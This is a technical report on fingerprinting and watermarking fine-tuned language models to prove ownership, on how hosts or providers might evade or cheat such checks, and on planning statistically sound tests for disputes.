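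Looser checks also produce more false positives. Suppose an unmarked model has a 3% chance of giving the one-word response "lemon" at the start of its answer and a 10% chance of using the word somewhere. If the provider tries 20 such keys and requires seven matches, the strict check wrongly identifies an unmarked model about once in 800,000 tests, and the loose check about once in 420. Requiring 11 matches brings the loose check's rate below one in a million, but if only 60% of the fingerprints still work, it also lowers the chance of catching a marked copy from about 99% to about 76%.

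The problem is worst for plausible responses like Perinucleus's, which also harm the model least. EditMF's responses are names of characters in novels that don't exist, so an unmarked model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. The owner can therefore ask about each novel in four different ways and accept a single correct name. On Llama, about 30% of the fingerprints passed this check despite the host's interference, compared with none when the owner asked only once.

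Nasery and colleagues recommend checks that don't depend on the model repeating memorised text. *KinGuard* takes this approach, comparing the meaning of an answer with the private knowledge the model was taught. When its researchers tried to draw fixed responses out of marked models, they exposed all of Instructional Fingerprinting's, half of Chain & Hash's and none of KinGuard's. That makes KinGuard's mark harder to discover, but it doesn't show whether the mark could still be detected if a host altered the answers.

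### Unusual confidence in the secret answer

Fingerprint training pushes the probability of the secret response towards 100%. In five of the schemes, the model ends up giving this response a noticeably higher probability than its ordinary answers. A host with the weights can detect these high probabilities and interfere only where they appear, which leaves most users' answers unchanged.

Nasery and colleagues recommend responses that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. FPEdit comes closer to this because it edits the weights directly and leaves the model less certain.

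But a less confident fingerprint is more easily lost in further training, as the Perinucleus tests showed. The provider must therefore choose between a mark that an attentive host can spot and one that a customer's next update may erase. Instructional Fingerprinting, which often survived further training when other schemes didn't, has all four weaknesses.

More keys can make up for some of the lost confidence. Suppose the host samples words at random, and the model gives each key's expected response 40% of the time. With 20 keys and a pass mark of seven, the provider catches the copy 75% of the time. Using 40 keys and a pass mark of ten raises that to 98%, with fewer false positives.

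If the customer trains the copy further and the odds of each response fall to a fifth of what they were, each probability drops to about 12%, and the 40 keys produce about five matches instead of 16. The copy will then almost always pass as unmarked unless the provider tries several hundred keys. A host that always picks the most likely word may never give the responses.

A provider could plant some fingerprints firmly and others lightly. It could use the firm ones to catch a customer who retrains the copy without looking for marks. The light ones would be more likely to go unnoticed by a host that watches for unusual confidence. A host that both retrains the copy and watches for unusual confidence would probably still avoid detection.

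### Unnatural keys

Instructional Fingerprinting, MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo use keys that nobody would type. RoFL's keys are mixtures of scripts and word fragments found by a computer search. Nasery and colleagues compared the keys with real questions that people had asked chatbots, using a small language model to measure how unlikely each text was. The scores for the two groups barely overlapped, so a host could refuse the keys without refusing many customers' questions.

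*KinGuard* compares four methods' keys on a measure of surprise, where lower scores mean more natural text. ProFLingo's keys scored about 11,249, Instructional Fingerprinting's 1,048, Chain & Hash's 86 and KinGuard's own 15.

Natural keys get past a general-purpose filter. Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify fingerprint queries while avoiding false alarms. It flagged Instructional Fingerprinting's keys but none of the Perinucleus keys or the French questions used for the Domain-Specific Watermark. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary queries.

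Nasery and colleagues recommend keys that nobody can distinguish from real users' questions. Research on a related problem suggests that this may be difficult when the host knows the method. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied owners who want to know whether a host has tampered with an image classifier. These owners send test images whose labels are especially likely to change after tampering. Let Δ be the average probability that tampering changes a test image's label, minus the same average for ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues proved that the best possible detector of test images has an accuracy of at least

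(1 + |Δ|) / 2

where accuracy is the average of its success rates on test images and on ordinary ones. If Δ is zero, the formula guarantees only 50%, the same as guessing. For the most sensitive of the five methods they examined, Δ was 0.42, which guarantees about 71%. Practical detectors did far better and recognised 96% to 100% of test images when the host knew which method the owner was using. When the detector had never seen the method, it caught only 54% of one method's images. Making the images harder to recognise removed most of their advantage over ordinary ones.

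The comparison with fingerprints is loose, because a fingerprint key can be an ordinary sentence that is unusual only in the answer it gets. But it gives a provider another reason not to reveal its marking method. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that no set of test questions can prove a model's identity if the host has tuned its system to pass them. A check that fails to find the mark is therefore weak evidence that a suspect is innocent.

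### Traces in ordinary answers

A mark should appear only when the provider looks for it, but three of the schemes leave traces elsewhere. Instructional Fingerprinting's shared response sometimes appears without a key. In a model with 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints, several keys can share a response word, and Nasery and colleagues also found that the model used some of these words unusually often in ordinary text.

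They found a larger leak in Domain-Specific Watermarks. They trained a small Llama model to watermark its answers to medical questions, then had it write about other subjects. About 35% of these texts passed a watermark test that only 1% of unmarked texts should pass. A host with the weights could learn part of the secret pattern from this leak and counteract it. Doing so hid the watermark in 65% of answers to medical questions and reduced the model's ability by 8%.

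Gloaguen and colleagues could detect their watermark only on its chosen subject. The subject may explain the difference. They had marked French text, which shares few words with English, whereas English medical answers share most of their vocabulary with other English text.

The 65% figure also understates what the provider could detect, because it counts each answer separately. If 35 of 100 answers pass a test that unmarked text passes 1% of the time, the provider has overwhelming evidence. Testing the answers together would make the evidence even stronger. The typical answer scored about 1.6 standard deviations above unmarked text despite the host's interference. If the average were the same, 100 answers tested together would score about 16 standard deviations above it.

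Nasery and colleagues recommend that fingerprints be independent, so that someone who discovers one learns nothing about the rest, and that nobody be able to reveal them by prompting the model. A fine-tuning service should also give each customer's watermark its own secret. Otherwise, one customer who learned the pattern could help all the others hide it. However, independent fingerprints may be less persistent, because fingerprints that share a response seem to survive retraining better.

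### How far the results apply

The evaluation assumes that the host has the weights and controls every answer. A customer of a hosted-only service can edit the text on its own website but can't see the model's probabilities or change how it picks words. Someone who posts the weights online can't control how other people run them, so the mark appears as soon as anyone uses them normally. Even a successful host only uses its own software to hide the mark, which is still in the weights if they leak or the provider obtains them some other way.

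The largest models tested had about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the private models a provider would most want to protect. Those larger models may be no easier to protect, because in the tests the larger models lost less ability than the smaller ones when the host interfered. The evaluation also left out models that reason at length or use tools. A host might have more trouble with those, since changing a few early words could spoil a long calculation, but their final answers also give the host more text to edit.

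Interference did the most damage on trivia questions, which need short, factual answers. Many customised copies do similar work, such as looking up a product code or choosing a category. Hiding a mark in one of these could degrade the host's service more than the general benchmarks suggest.

### Designs tested against interfering hosts

Gloaguen and colleagues tested their French watermark against hosts that reworded queries or answers, translated them into Chinese and back, or pushed the model to reply in English. The researchers detected the watermark every time, even when the host used a rewriting model built to remove watermarks. The signal in each answer became weaker, but 1,000 answers together were enough to detect it. None of these hosts tried to learn the watermark from the weights, so the results don't show how well it would withstand the method Nasery and colleagues evaluated.

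In the same tests, Perinucleus fingerprints survived rewording in the smallest model but not in the largest. But Gloaguen and colleagues set a very demanding pass mark. They assumed that an unmarked model could match a third of the keys by chance, so they required about 401 matches out of 1,024. At the average chance of 1.4% per key mentioned earlier, an unmarked model would match only about 14. A lower pass mark might have identified more of the copies.

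*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint designed for cases where a thief controls the model's answers. A trusted registry generates a secret key for the owner and uses it to build an encoder, a small network that turns ordinary text into a coded string. The owner trains the model to turn these strings back into the original text. The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief with the weights doesn't have it. To check a suspect model, a judge encodes a passage, sends the model the string and measures how closely the answer matches the passage.

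The model gives its answer in an error-correcting code, which adds extra symbols so that the judge can repair damage. If n symbols of text become N symbols of code, the judge can recover the text exactly as long as the host has changed no more than

(N − n) / 2

of them. Ten symbols stretched to 20 can survive five changes. In a standard code of this kind, deleting one symbol shifts all the later ones and can count as many changes, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the repair is incomplete, the judge can still accept a close match.

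Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal worked every time on 12 models, including when the host deleted words, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the answer. It also survived when a thief who had seen one key and its response trained the model to forget them. Planting the fingerprint in a model with 13 billion weights took five minutes on one graphics chip, so it would be practical for a service with many customers.

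On a set of language tests, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 60% to 59%, but Mistral 7B's fell from 64% to 55%, a bigger drop than most paying customers would accept. Like RoFL's keys, iSeal's are coded strings, so a host could probably refuse them just as easily. The error-correcting code can repair an altered answer, but it can't help if the host gives no answer.

Cheng and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2024, teaching the model a secret rule that links many possible keys to their responses so that a host couldn't escape detection by blocking the few keys it had already seen. A rule that worked on ordinary sentences could combine iSeal's large supply of keys with Perinucleus's natural appearance. It would still have to avoid leaving traces that let the host work out the rule.

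A provider that delivers private weights should add a hosting trial to its pre-release tests, in which the staff who try to remove the mark also run a marked copy and try to hide the mark while keeping the answers useful. If they can hide nearly every response that would reveal the mark, with almost no loss of usefulness, the provider should not rely on black-box checks to catch a determined host.

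## Testing a suspect model and proving the claim

If a provider finds a chatbot that seems to be running a customer's copy of its model, a few correct responses to secret keys would convince its own engineers. But a lawyer for the company hosting the chatbot would ask how often an unrelated model gives the same responses, and whether the provider chose its evidence after seeing the answers. The provider can answer both questions only if it plans the test before sending the first query.

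### The order of a check

1. Before delivering a copy, deposit a dated, sealed record of its keys and responses with a third party.
2. When a suspect appears, write down how many keys to try, how many must match, what counts as a match and how often to ask each key.
3. Pick the keys at random from those not yet used for that copy.
4. Put the same keys to several unrelated models and to the unmarked base, on the provider's own machines so that no other host sees them.
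5. Query the suspect, starting a new conversation for each key, and save every answer in full.
6. Count the matches and calculate how often an unmarked model would do as well.
7. Mark the keys as used and file the plan, the answers and the result.

The second step matters most, because a provider that sets the pass mark after seeing the score can make almost any score a pass. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, say a judge should fix one pass mark before receiving any claim and apply it to all of them. Using the highest score among unrelated models would make false claims easy, while using the lowest score among known copies would let altered copies go undetected, so they prefer an average over both groups. The plan must also set how closely an answer has to match, since looser matching catches more altered copies but also more innocent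 models.

### How often an unmarked model would pass

Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit on the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance that a model without the fingerprints passes:

FPR ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

Here M is the number of keys tried and m is the number of matches required. The provider drew each response at random from k candidate tokens, and k is 3 in most of the experiments. A model that never learned the pairs has at most a 1 in k chance of matching each secret response, so it averages at most M/k matches. The formula gives an upper bound on the chance that such a model gets at least m matches, and it applies only when m is larger than M/k.

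If a check requires 10 matches from 16 keys, M/k is 5.33 and m is 4.67 above it. The square of 4.67 is 21.8, and multiplying by 2/16 gives 2.72. The limit is exp(−2.72), or about 6.6%, which is far too high to support an accusation.

With 60 matches from 100 keys, M/k is 33.3, the gap is 26.7 and its square is 711. Multiplying by 2/100 gives 14.2, so the limit is about 7 in 10 million. The share of correct responses is slightly lower than in the first case, but the evidence is about 100,000 times stronger. By this formula, it is exactly as strong as the evidence from 16 matches out of 16.

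A copy that has lost many of its fingerprints can therefore still be identified if enough keys remain to test. The table shows roughly how many keys are needed to bring the limit below one in a million.

| Share of keys that match | Keys needed if k = 3 | Keys needed if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 9 |
| 80% | 32 | 15 |
| 60% | 98 | 28 |
| 50% | 250 | 44 |
| 40% | 1,555 | 77 |

When k is 3, no number of keys is enough if fewer than a third of them survive. Nasery and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed flat up to k = 10, so a provider that expects to lose many keys could draw each response from ten candidates instead, after checking that the less likely responses also persist.

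The pass mark should be lower than the share of fingerprints the provider expects to survive. With a pass mark of 60 out of 100, a copy in which 77% of the fingerprints still work will almost always pass, but one in which only 60% still work will pass little more than half the time.

The limit is also very cautious. If an unmarked model matched a third of the keys, it would reach 10 out of 16 only 1.6% of the time. Ordinary models match far fewer, and at a 3% chance per key, one would reach 10 out of 16 about four times in a trillion checks. The provider should report both figures. The limit holds for any suspect model, as long as the draw was random and secret. The smaller figure also depends on the suspect resembling the unrelated models the provider tested.

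### Testing 2,048 customers at once

When a provider compares a suspect model with every customer's fingerprints, multiplying the limit on the chance of a false match in one comparison by the number of comparisons gives a safe overall limit. For 2,048 customers with separate keys, the overall limit is 0.14% if the provider requires 60 matches out of 100. If it requires 10 out of 16, the product is more than 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

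Checking more suspects also raises the chance of a false match. If a provider checked 500 websites a year against all 2,048 customers, it would make about a million comparisons. Requiring 60 out of 100 would allow up to 0.7 false matches a year, and requiring 78 out of 130 would bring that below 0.01.

Trying 100 separate keys for each customer would take 204,800 queries. The provider can use far fewer by testing in two rounds. It first tries a few keys per customer to find the most likely customer, then tries 100 new keys for that customer alone and ignores the earlier answers. Because the second round tests only one customer, the limit stays at 7 in 10 million. If customers share fingerprints from a common pool, the provider still has to compare their scores.

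### Fingerprints that a check uses up

Nasery and colleagues assume that a fingerprint is useless after one test, because a host can log the keys it receives and then block or publish them.

A provider that tries 100 keys per check gets ten checks from 1,024 fingerprints. Embedding eight times as many fingerprints would allow only about three times as many checks. With 8,192 fingerprints, only about 60% survived further training in tests, so a pass mark of 60 out of 100 is too risky. The provider could instead require 125 out of 250, with about the same limit on false positives, and would get 32 checks.

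One serious case could take three sets of keys, one each to find the customer, confirm the match and repeat the test in front of a judge. Xiong and colleagues point out that in a lawsuit the owner has to show the other side at least one key and its response. The accused host could pass that pair to someone else with the same model, who could train the model to forget the pair before the next lawsuit. In their design, iSeal, only the judge sends the queries and picks a different text each time the owner makes a claim. That protects the remaining fingerprints as long as both sides trust the judge and the registry that issues the secret.

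With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can prove that it knows a secret input that makes a model give a particular output, without revealing the input. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a system called ZKROWNN, whose proofs are about 128 bytes long and take under a second to verify. But making the proof involves running the model, which requires its weights. A provider testing someone else's chatbot doesn't have them, so it still has to send its secret inputs to the host. The method would be more useful when the suspect model's weights are available for anyone to download.

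### False claims and Chain & Hash

A dishonest claimant could find odd answers in a host's model and pass them off as fingerprints. The arithmetic above doesn't prevent this, but a sealed record of the fingerprints that predates the host's model does.

A date isn't always enough to prove a claim, however. Liu and colleagues studied image classifiers, which tend to make the same mistakes on certain slightly altered pictures. A claimant can register such pictures before a rival's model exists, and the rival's model will probably make the same mistakes on them. The researchers' false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar results for three methods that compare how models behave on test inputs. Once a false claimant had manipulated the comparison, unrelated models looked about as close to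 the claimant's model as real copies did.

Chain & Hash, by Russinovich and colleagues, takes away the claimant's freedom to choose the responses. It uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random and that nobody can steer. The provider writes a list Q of, say, ten questions and a list R of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ it calculates

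j = Hash(qᵢ ∥ Q ∥ R) mod 256

where ∥ joins the texts together. The provider then trains the model to answer qᵢ with response number j. Changing one word of one question changes the calculation for all ten. A judge can repeat it and confirm that the provider didn't pick the responses to suit the suspect. The chance that ten chosen answers all happen to agree with the hash is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

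Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim when two of the ten responses match. They assume that an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each response, which makes the false-positive rate about 1 in 22,000. Checking 2,048 customers would produce at least one false positive about 9% of the time. Requiring three matches cuts that chance to about 0.02%.

The two-match rule also leaves some room for false claims. A dishonest claimant could keep rewriting the list of questions until two of the responses dictated by the hash matched what the rival's model already outputs, which might take only about 22,000 lists. The provider should therefore combine the hash with the sealed, dated record. The judge should also put the same questions to unrelated models, because a match is not evidence for the claim if those models also answer "Sure".

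Because the hash covers the whole list, a judge can't verify one response without seeing all ten questions. A public claim therefore uses up the entire list, so a copy needs several separate lists. Nasery and colleagues suggest making the random draw for their own fingerprints with a hash that uses a secret key. Choosing among three candidates constrains each response much less than choosing among 256, so it would take about 50 such pairs to equal ten from Chain & Hash.

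When two parties both have working fingerprints, Russinovich and colleagues would settle the dispute by date. Suppose one company publishes a fingerprinted model, a second fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two can both claim the third company's model, but the first wins by showing that its fingerprint also works on the second company's version. A private copy has no public release to examine, so a fine-tuning service would have to rely on its archive and sealed records.

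### Hidden instructions and random sampling

A chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions from its host, can hide a fingerprint. In tests by Russinovich and colleagues, telling the model to talk like a pirate or to discuss only the weather defeated fingerprints in all three chat models when the team had trained the fingerprints in without such instructions.

Like Nasery and colleagues, the team dealt with this by including system prompts in the training. They had GPT-4 write a varied set of prompts and paired each secret question with many of them, keeping the question's response the same. A fingerprint's strength is the probability the model gives to the right response. After this training, random keys kept more than 99% of their strength, while natural keys averaged 82.8%. Perinucleus fingerprints fell below 10% under the same system prompts. A setting that formats the keys as chat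 messages raised their figure to about 90%, but the marked model then followed ordinary system prompts less reliably.

Repeating a failed check can overcome interference from a system prompt, but it also gives an unmarked model more chances to pass. Russinovich and colleagues report how many rounds of ten questions give a 99% chance of two correct responses. One marked model needed 25 rounds after further training, and another needed 270 under a system prompt. At their rate of one accidental match in 1,000, an unmarked model would pass about 2% of the time in 25 rounds and about 72% of the time in 270, so a success after 270 rounds is very weak evidence that a model is marked.

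The same problem arises when a host picks words at random. Asking each key several times gives a marked copy more chances to produce its response. But if any match counts, a model whose answers vary among all three candidates will eventually match every key, and the limit based on k no longer holds. The provider could count only the most common answer to each key. Nasery and colleagues instead train two responses for each key, so that the model's two most likely answers are both correct. This raises the detection rate when the host samples more randomly, but it also gives an unmarked model two ways to match.

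### Conversations passed between models

A reseller may answer the first few messages of a conversation with the expensive model a customer has paid for and then switch to a cheaper one. Tian (2026) studied this practice in *Contagious Fingerprints*. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so the later messages cost the most. Switching after four of eight exchanges saved the reseller 52% to 61% of the bill.

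Tian used software that recognises a model by its writing style. The software identified DeepSeek as an impostor 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when DeepSeek had taken over from Claude Sonnet partway through. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's maker, detection fell from 87% to 54%. The new model had picked up the style of the earlier messages. When Tian rewrote those messages in a third model's style, the new model's replies moved towards that style.

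Long conversations also change the random choices honest models make. When asked for a random digit, Gemma, an open model from Google, chose 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one. A test that compared its random choices with those from new conversations wrongly flagged it every time, and wrongly flagged an honest Sonnet in 28% of sessions.

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, gives the genuine model the same conversation and asks it for several replies. Software then scores how much each reply resembles the genuine model's usual style. If L of the n genuine replies score lower than the suspect's, and no scores are tied, the suspect gets

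u = (L + V) / (n + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. An honest host's u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to get low values. Suppose the suspect comes last against four genuine replies in each of four messages, with V at 0.5 each time. Every u is then 0.1. The test adds up −2 log u for the four messages, which gives 18.4, and the cutoff for a 5% false-positive rate is 15.5, so the host fails.

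With Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol as the genuine models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions after four messages and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. Checking four messages against Sonnet cost about $0.45. The genuine model's replies had to be collected around the same time as the suspect's. When Tian collected them two to four days later, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. Tian also recommends deciding in advance how long the test will be and how its results will be combined.

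These experiments concern writing style and random choices, not planted keys and responses, so they don't show that a secret response fades in a long conversation. They still support sending each key in a new conversation, and also testing the archived copy in long conversations in case the host adds hidden text. LINEUP can't replace a fingerprint, because it is a test for differences between two models that are presumed to be the same, and finding no difference is weak support for an accusation of theft.

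A host that splits its traffic between models is a bigger problem for a fingerprint check. If half the queries go to another model, a copy that would have matched 77 keys out of 100 matches about 39. That result fails a pass mark of 60 and counts as almost no evidence under the cautious limit. But 39 matches are hard to explain by chance if unrelated models match only two or three of the same keys. The provider should record the first check as inconclusive and plan another, with new keys and a pass mark suited to split traffic.

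### What a match proves

A match that passes a properly planned check shows that the suspect model learned the secret pairs, which the provider's records link to one customer's job. It doesn't show whether the customer leaked the model or had it stolen, or whether the host has a licence that the provider's investigators don't know about. The model would respond to the fingerprint test the same way in each case, so if the provider thought a leak by the customer was twice as likely as a theft before the test, it should still think so afterwards.

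The 7 in 10 million is therefore the chance that a model without the fingerprints would pass, not the chance that the customer is innocent. Download records or an extra mark added at delivery can help show who leaked the copy. A hash can't help if the provider leaked it, because the pairs would still be genuine.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, make a similar distinction for watermarked text. A positive result shows that a text carries a provider's watermark, but not who submitted or edited it, and a negative result doesn't prove that a human wrote it. They recommend three possible verdicts (supported, not supported and inconclusive) and a signed report for each test. A fingerprint report could use the same format and include the date of the plan, the version of the keys, every answer with its timestamp, the results for unrelated models and the calculated error rate.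 It should name the customer's fine-tuning job rather than accuse the customer.

### Fingerprints in real disputes

No court ruling or public licensing dispute appears to have depended on a planted fingerprint. The known cases relied on comparisons of weights, code or unusual abilities, such as the bamboo-script test in the Llama3-V affair.

The closest court case concerns a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, accused the company behind the B612 camera app of copying its model. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found the two models highly similar in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that process the image. The defendant gave no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling for Douyin under unfair-competition law,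 but held that copyright law didn't protect the model.

Public accusations based on weights have a mixed record. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared how widely the weights vary in different layers of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and alleged that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. In January 2026 the head of another company made a similar accusation against the Korean developer Upstage, citing 96.8% similarity between some parameters of its Solar Open 100B and those of a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage opened its training records at a public session the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Its chief executive argued that these parameters, which rescale the signals inside a model, would look alike in any two language models. The accuser apologised a day later, admitting that he had gone public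 before cross-checking. Comparing several unrelated models first would have shown whether 96.8% was unusual.

Xiong and colleagues consider weight comparisons impractical in lawsuits because a false claimant could use them to obtain a rival's model. But the Beijing court relied on such a comparison, and a neutral expert could make one without giving either side the other's weights. A provider with a fingerprint match and an archived copy could ask a court to order this. The match would give the court a reason to do so, and the comparison would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's secret list.

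## Marks placed by the customer

A customer pays for the training and supplies the data, but the finished model may sit on the provider's machines, where someone could steal it. The provider might also charge for training it never did. The customer may want a mark to help detect either problem. It can't edit the weights of a hosted model, but it can put a mark in the training file it writes.

### How Double-I Watermark works

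Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Double-I Watermark*, designed a mark for customers who train through a service's API, the interface for uploading data and sending queries. The customer adds several hundred yes-or-no questions to its training data. In one version, each question asks whether a sentence begins with a fruit. The question has an unusual label in front of it, "(listen)", and the sentence starts with two stray letters. There are two kinds of example:

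- In a trigger example, the letters are the customer's secret pair, such as "ms", and the answer is "Yes", although "ms" is not a fruit.
- In a reference example, the letters are any other pair, and the answer is "No".

In another version, the secret is a label on the question itself, and the reference examples omit it. The secret can therefore go in either the "input" or the "instruction" field of the training data, which explains the name "Double-I".

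Without the reference examples, the models learned to answer "Yes" to every question of this form. Such answers are weak evidence of a mark, because an unmarked model can give them too. Llama 1, for example, answered "Yes" to a plain fruit question for 190 of 200 random sentences.

To check a suspect, the customer asks N new questions of each kind, usually 100. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to a of the trigger questions and b of the reference questions. If the a + b yeses had fallen at random among all 2N questions, the chance of exactly this split would be

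P = C(N, a) · C(N, b) / C(2N, a + b)

where C(N, a) is the number of ways to choose a questions from N. Fisher's exact test adds up this chance for every split at least as unlikely. If the model answers "Yes" to all 100 trigger questions and no reference questions, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Li and colleagues accept the mark if it is below 10⁻⁸.

The test shows that a model answers the two kinds of question differently, but not necessarily that somebody marked it. One unmarked copy of Llama 2 answered "Yes" to 47 of 100 trigger questions and 26 of 100 reference questions. That result is far from the threshold, but the same rates over 500 questions of each kind would pass it. The customer should fix the number of questions in advance and also try them on unmarked models.

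### Detection, harm and survival

Li and colleagues trained Llama 1 and Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, on 22,960 financial examples plus the marked examples. They tried three versions of the mark on each model, using both LoRA and full training. All 12 marked models answered every test question as planned.

Marked copies reportedly scored between 0.5% below and 1% above unmarked copies on benchmarks. The same results include a large exception, a fully trained Llama 1 copy that scored 35.7% on a reading test with the mark and 48.5% without it. The low score may be a misprint, since the other marked copies did about as well as unmarked ones on that test.

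Rounding to 8 bits or deleting 20% of the weights did not affect the mark. The mark also survived further training on similar financial data when the customer's job had trained all the weights. It was weaker when both the customer's job and the later training used LoRA, as the table shows.

| Where the secret is | Llama 1: "Yes" to trigger / reference questions | Llama 2: "Yes" to trigger / reference questions |
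|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | 98 / 61 | 44 / 3 |
| Anywhere in a list of words | 84 / 3 | 100 / 0 |
| Label on the question | 100 / 0 | 95 / 0 |

All six results still pass the test, the weakest with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. But most services train adapters, so this case matters most to their customers.

Li and colleagues suggest adding several marks in case one fades. They put three in a Llama model and retrained it. Two remained clear, but for the third, the model answered yes to 100 trigger questions and 81 reference questions. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a million, which is not rare enough to meet their threshold. In a separate test with ten marks, retraining erased two. Because one surviving mark is enough, they recommend using fewer than five.

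Whether the model learns the customer's mark also depends on the provider's training settings. LoRA failed to teach two of the three marks when Li and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A customer should therefore test its mark as soon as it receives the fine-tuned copy.

A hostile host might try to refuse the test questions by filtering out improbable text, but Li and colleagues concluded that such a filter would miss them. In the version of the mark they measured, the label and secret letters raised a text's perplexity by about 7 on average, which is small compared with the variation among ordinary examples (mean 48, standard deviation 21). The filter judges each question separately. Li and colleagues didn't test a host that compares queries, which would probably notice 200 near-identical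 questions about fruit and could refuse them.

### How vTune checks the provider's work

*vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to check whether the provider did the training. The customer copies a few of its own examples, adds the same trigger phrase to the end of each copied question and puts the same signature phrase before each normal answer. A language model writes both phrases to suit the data. In a set of recipes, one signature began "To create this signature dessert".

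When the copy is ready, the customer sends n marked questions and counts the answers that begin with the signature. Suppose a provider has skipped the training but knows which model wrote the signature and what instruction it received. Its best strategy is to guess the likeliest signature, which is right with probability p. The test puts the chance of at least k matches at

P(matches ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

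This formula treats the matches as independent, but a provider that guesses the shared signature correctly once will be right every time, so p itself is the safer figure. Zhang and colleagues estimate p at around 10⁻⁴⁰ from 1,600 sampled signatures. A more likely signature could be missing from that sample, so the true value may be much larger, but the evidence would still be convincing if p were many orders of magnitude larger.

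The tests used Gemma 2B and two sizes of Llama 2 on seven datasets, covering recipes, mathematics, conversations, reading comprehension, Japanese news, medicine and code. Marked examples generally made up about 0.5% of the data. In a test with recipes, five marked examples were enough to teach the model the signature, even among 100,000 ordinary ones, but with one or two it did not learn the signature at all. Ten queries were enough to detect the signature in every setup. The marks had little effect on the models' scores, and the signature never appeared in answers to 100 ordinary questions.

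Zhang and colleagues also sent marked data to OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models responded to every marked question with the signature, so OpenAI had evidently trained them on the data.

A missing signature is weaker evidence, because an honestly trained model may not give it. After honest training, Llama 2 7B gave the signature for only 36% of the marked Japanese questions. At that rate, an honest provider would fail a ten-query test about 73% of the time if the customer required five matches, and about 1% of the time if the customer required one. The number of passes through the data also matters, and after one pass over the mathematics data, Gemma had learned none of the signatures.

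### Attempts to cheat vTune

Zhang and colleagues considered a provider that saves money by training on only part of the data. With 50 marked examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of 50%, the provider would need to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. But most of their experiments used a pass mark of 10%, and by the same calculation 9% of the data would be enough.

The calculation probably overstates the customer's protection, because it assumes that the model gives the signature only for marked questions it has seen in training. All the marked questions share one trigger, so a model that has learned it from five examples will probably give the signature for the other 45 too. A provider that trained on a tenth of the data would get at least five marked examples more often than not. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that vTune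 catches only a provider that skips the training completely. That slightly understates what vTune can catch, but it is more accurate than the 51% figure.

A customer could make the test stricter by using 20 different trigger-and-signature pairs with five examples each, though nobody has tested this design. A provider that kept a tenth of the data would rarely keep more than two examples of any pair, and two were too few to teach the model in the recipe test.

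A provider might instead look for the marked examples and train on those alone. When asked to find suspicious patterns, GPT-4o found the phrases in only one of 11 datasets, a small one in which a tenth of the examples were marked. Newer models would probably do better. Searching for repeated phrases worked better. In the recipe and reading datasets, a search for long phrases turned up at least part of the signature within the top 0.5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues consider this unreliable because the provider doesn't know the phrase's length, but the provider could try several lengths.

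Even a perfect result does not rule out shortcuts by the provider, such as using fewer passes than agreed or training an adapter when the customer paid for full training.

### Work since 2024

Neither method seems to have a direct successor. *Verifiable provenance*, from Ritual, where most of vTune's inventors worked, proposes using vTune to trace models after release. It lists as open questions whether the marks survive further training and whether they survive copying through a model's answers.

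In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) mixed examples with a trigger and a target word into instruction data for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The marks survived more instruction training followed by either preference optimisation or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the chance of an accidental match stayed below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ in every case. This independent result partly fills the gap in the evidence on reinforcement learning, although it doesn't cover training that teaches a model to reason at length.

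Other researchers use the training file for related purposes. *Identity Lock* (2025) locks a customised model to a secret wake word, so it is of little use to a thief who doesn't know the word. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) plants unusual pairings of words in a dataset and looks for them in a suspect model's answers. The method worked even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. *SLIM* (2026) is meant for someone who contributed only a tiny part of a training set. The last two methods could help a customer who suspects that the provider has reused its data for another model.

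Research on checking the provider's work has moved from marks to audits. In Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, the provider records the state of the model during training and sends the customer a cryptographic hash of each record. The customer later picks pieces of the training at random, and secure hardware on the provider's side repeats them and compares the results. The customer never sees the weights, so this can work for closed models. If a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 pieces, checking 10 of them would catch it about 65% of the time. Recording added 11% to 28% to the training time of a model with 14 billion weights, whereas vTune adds about 1%.

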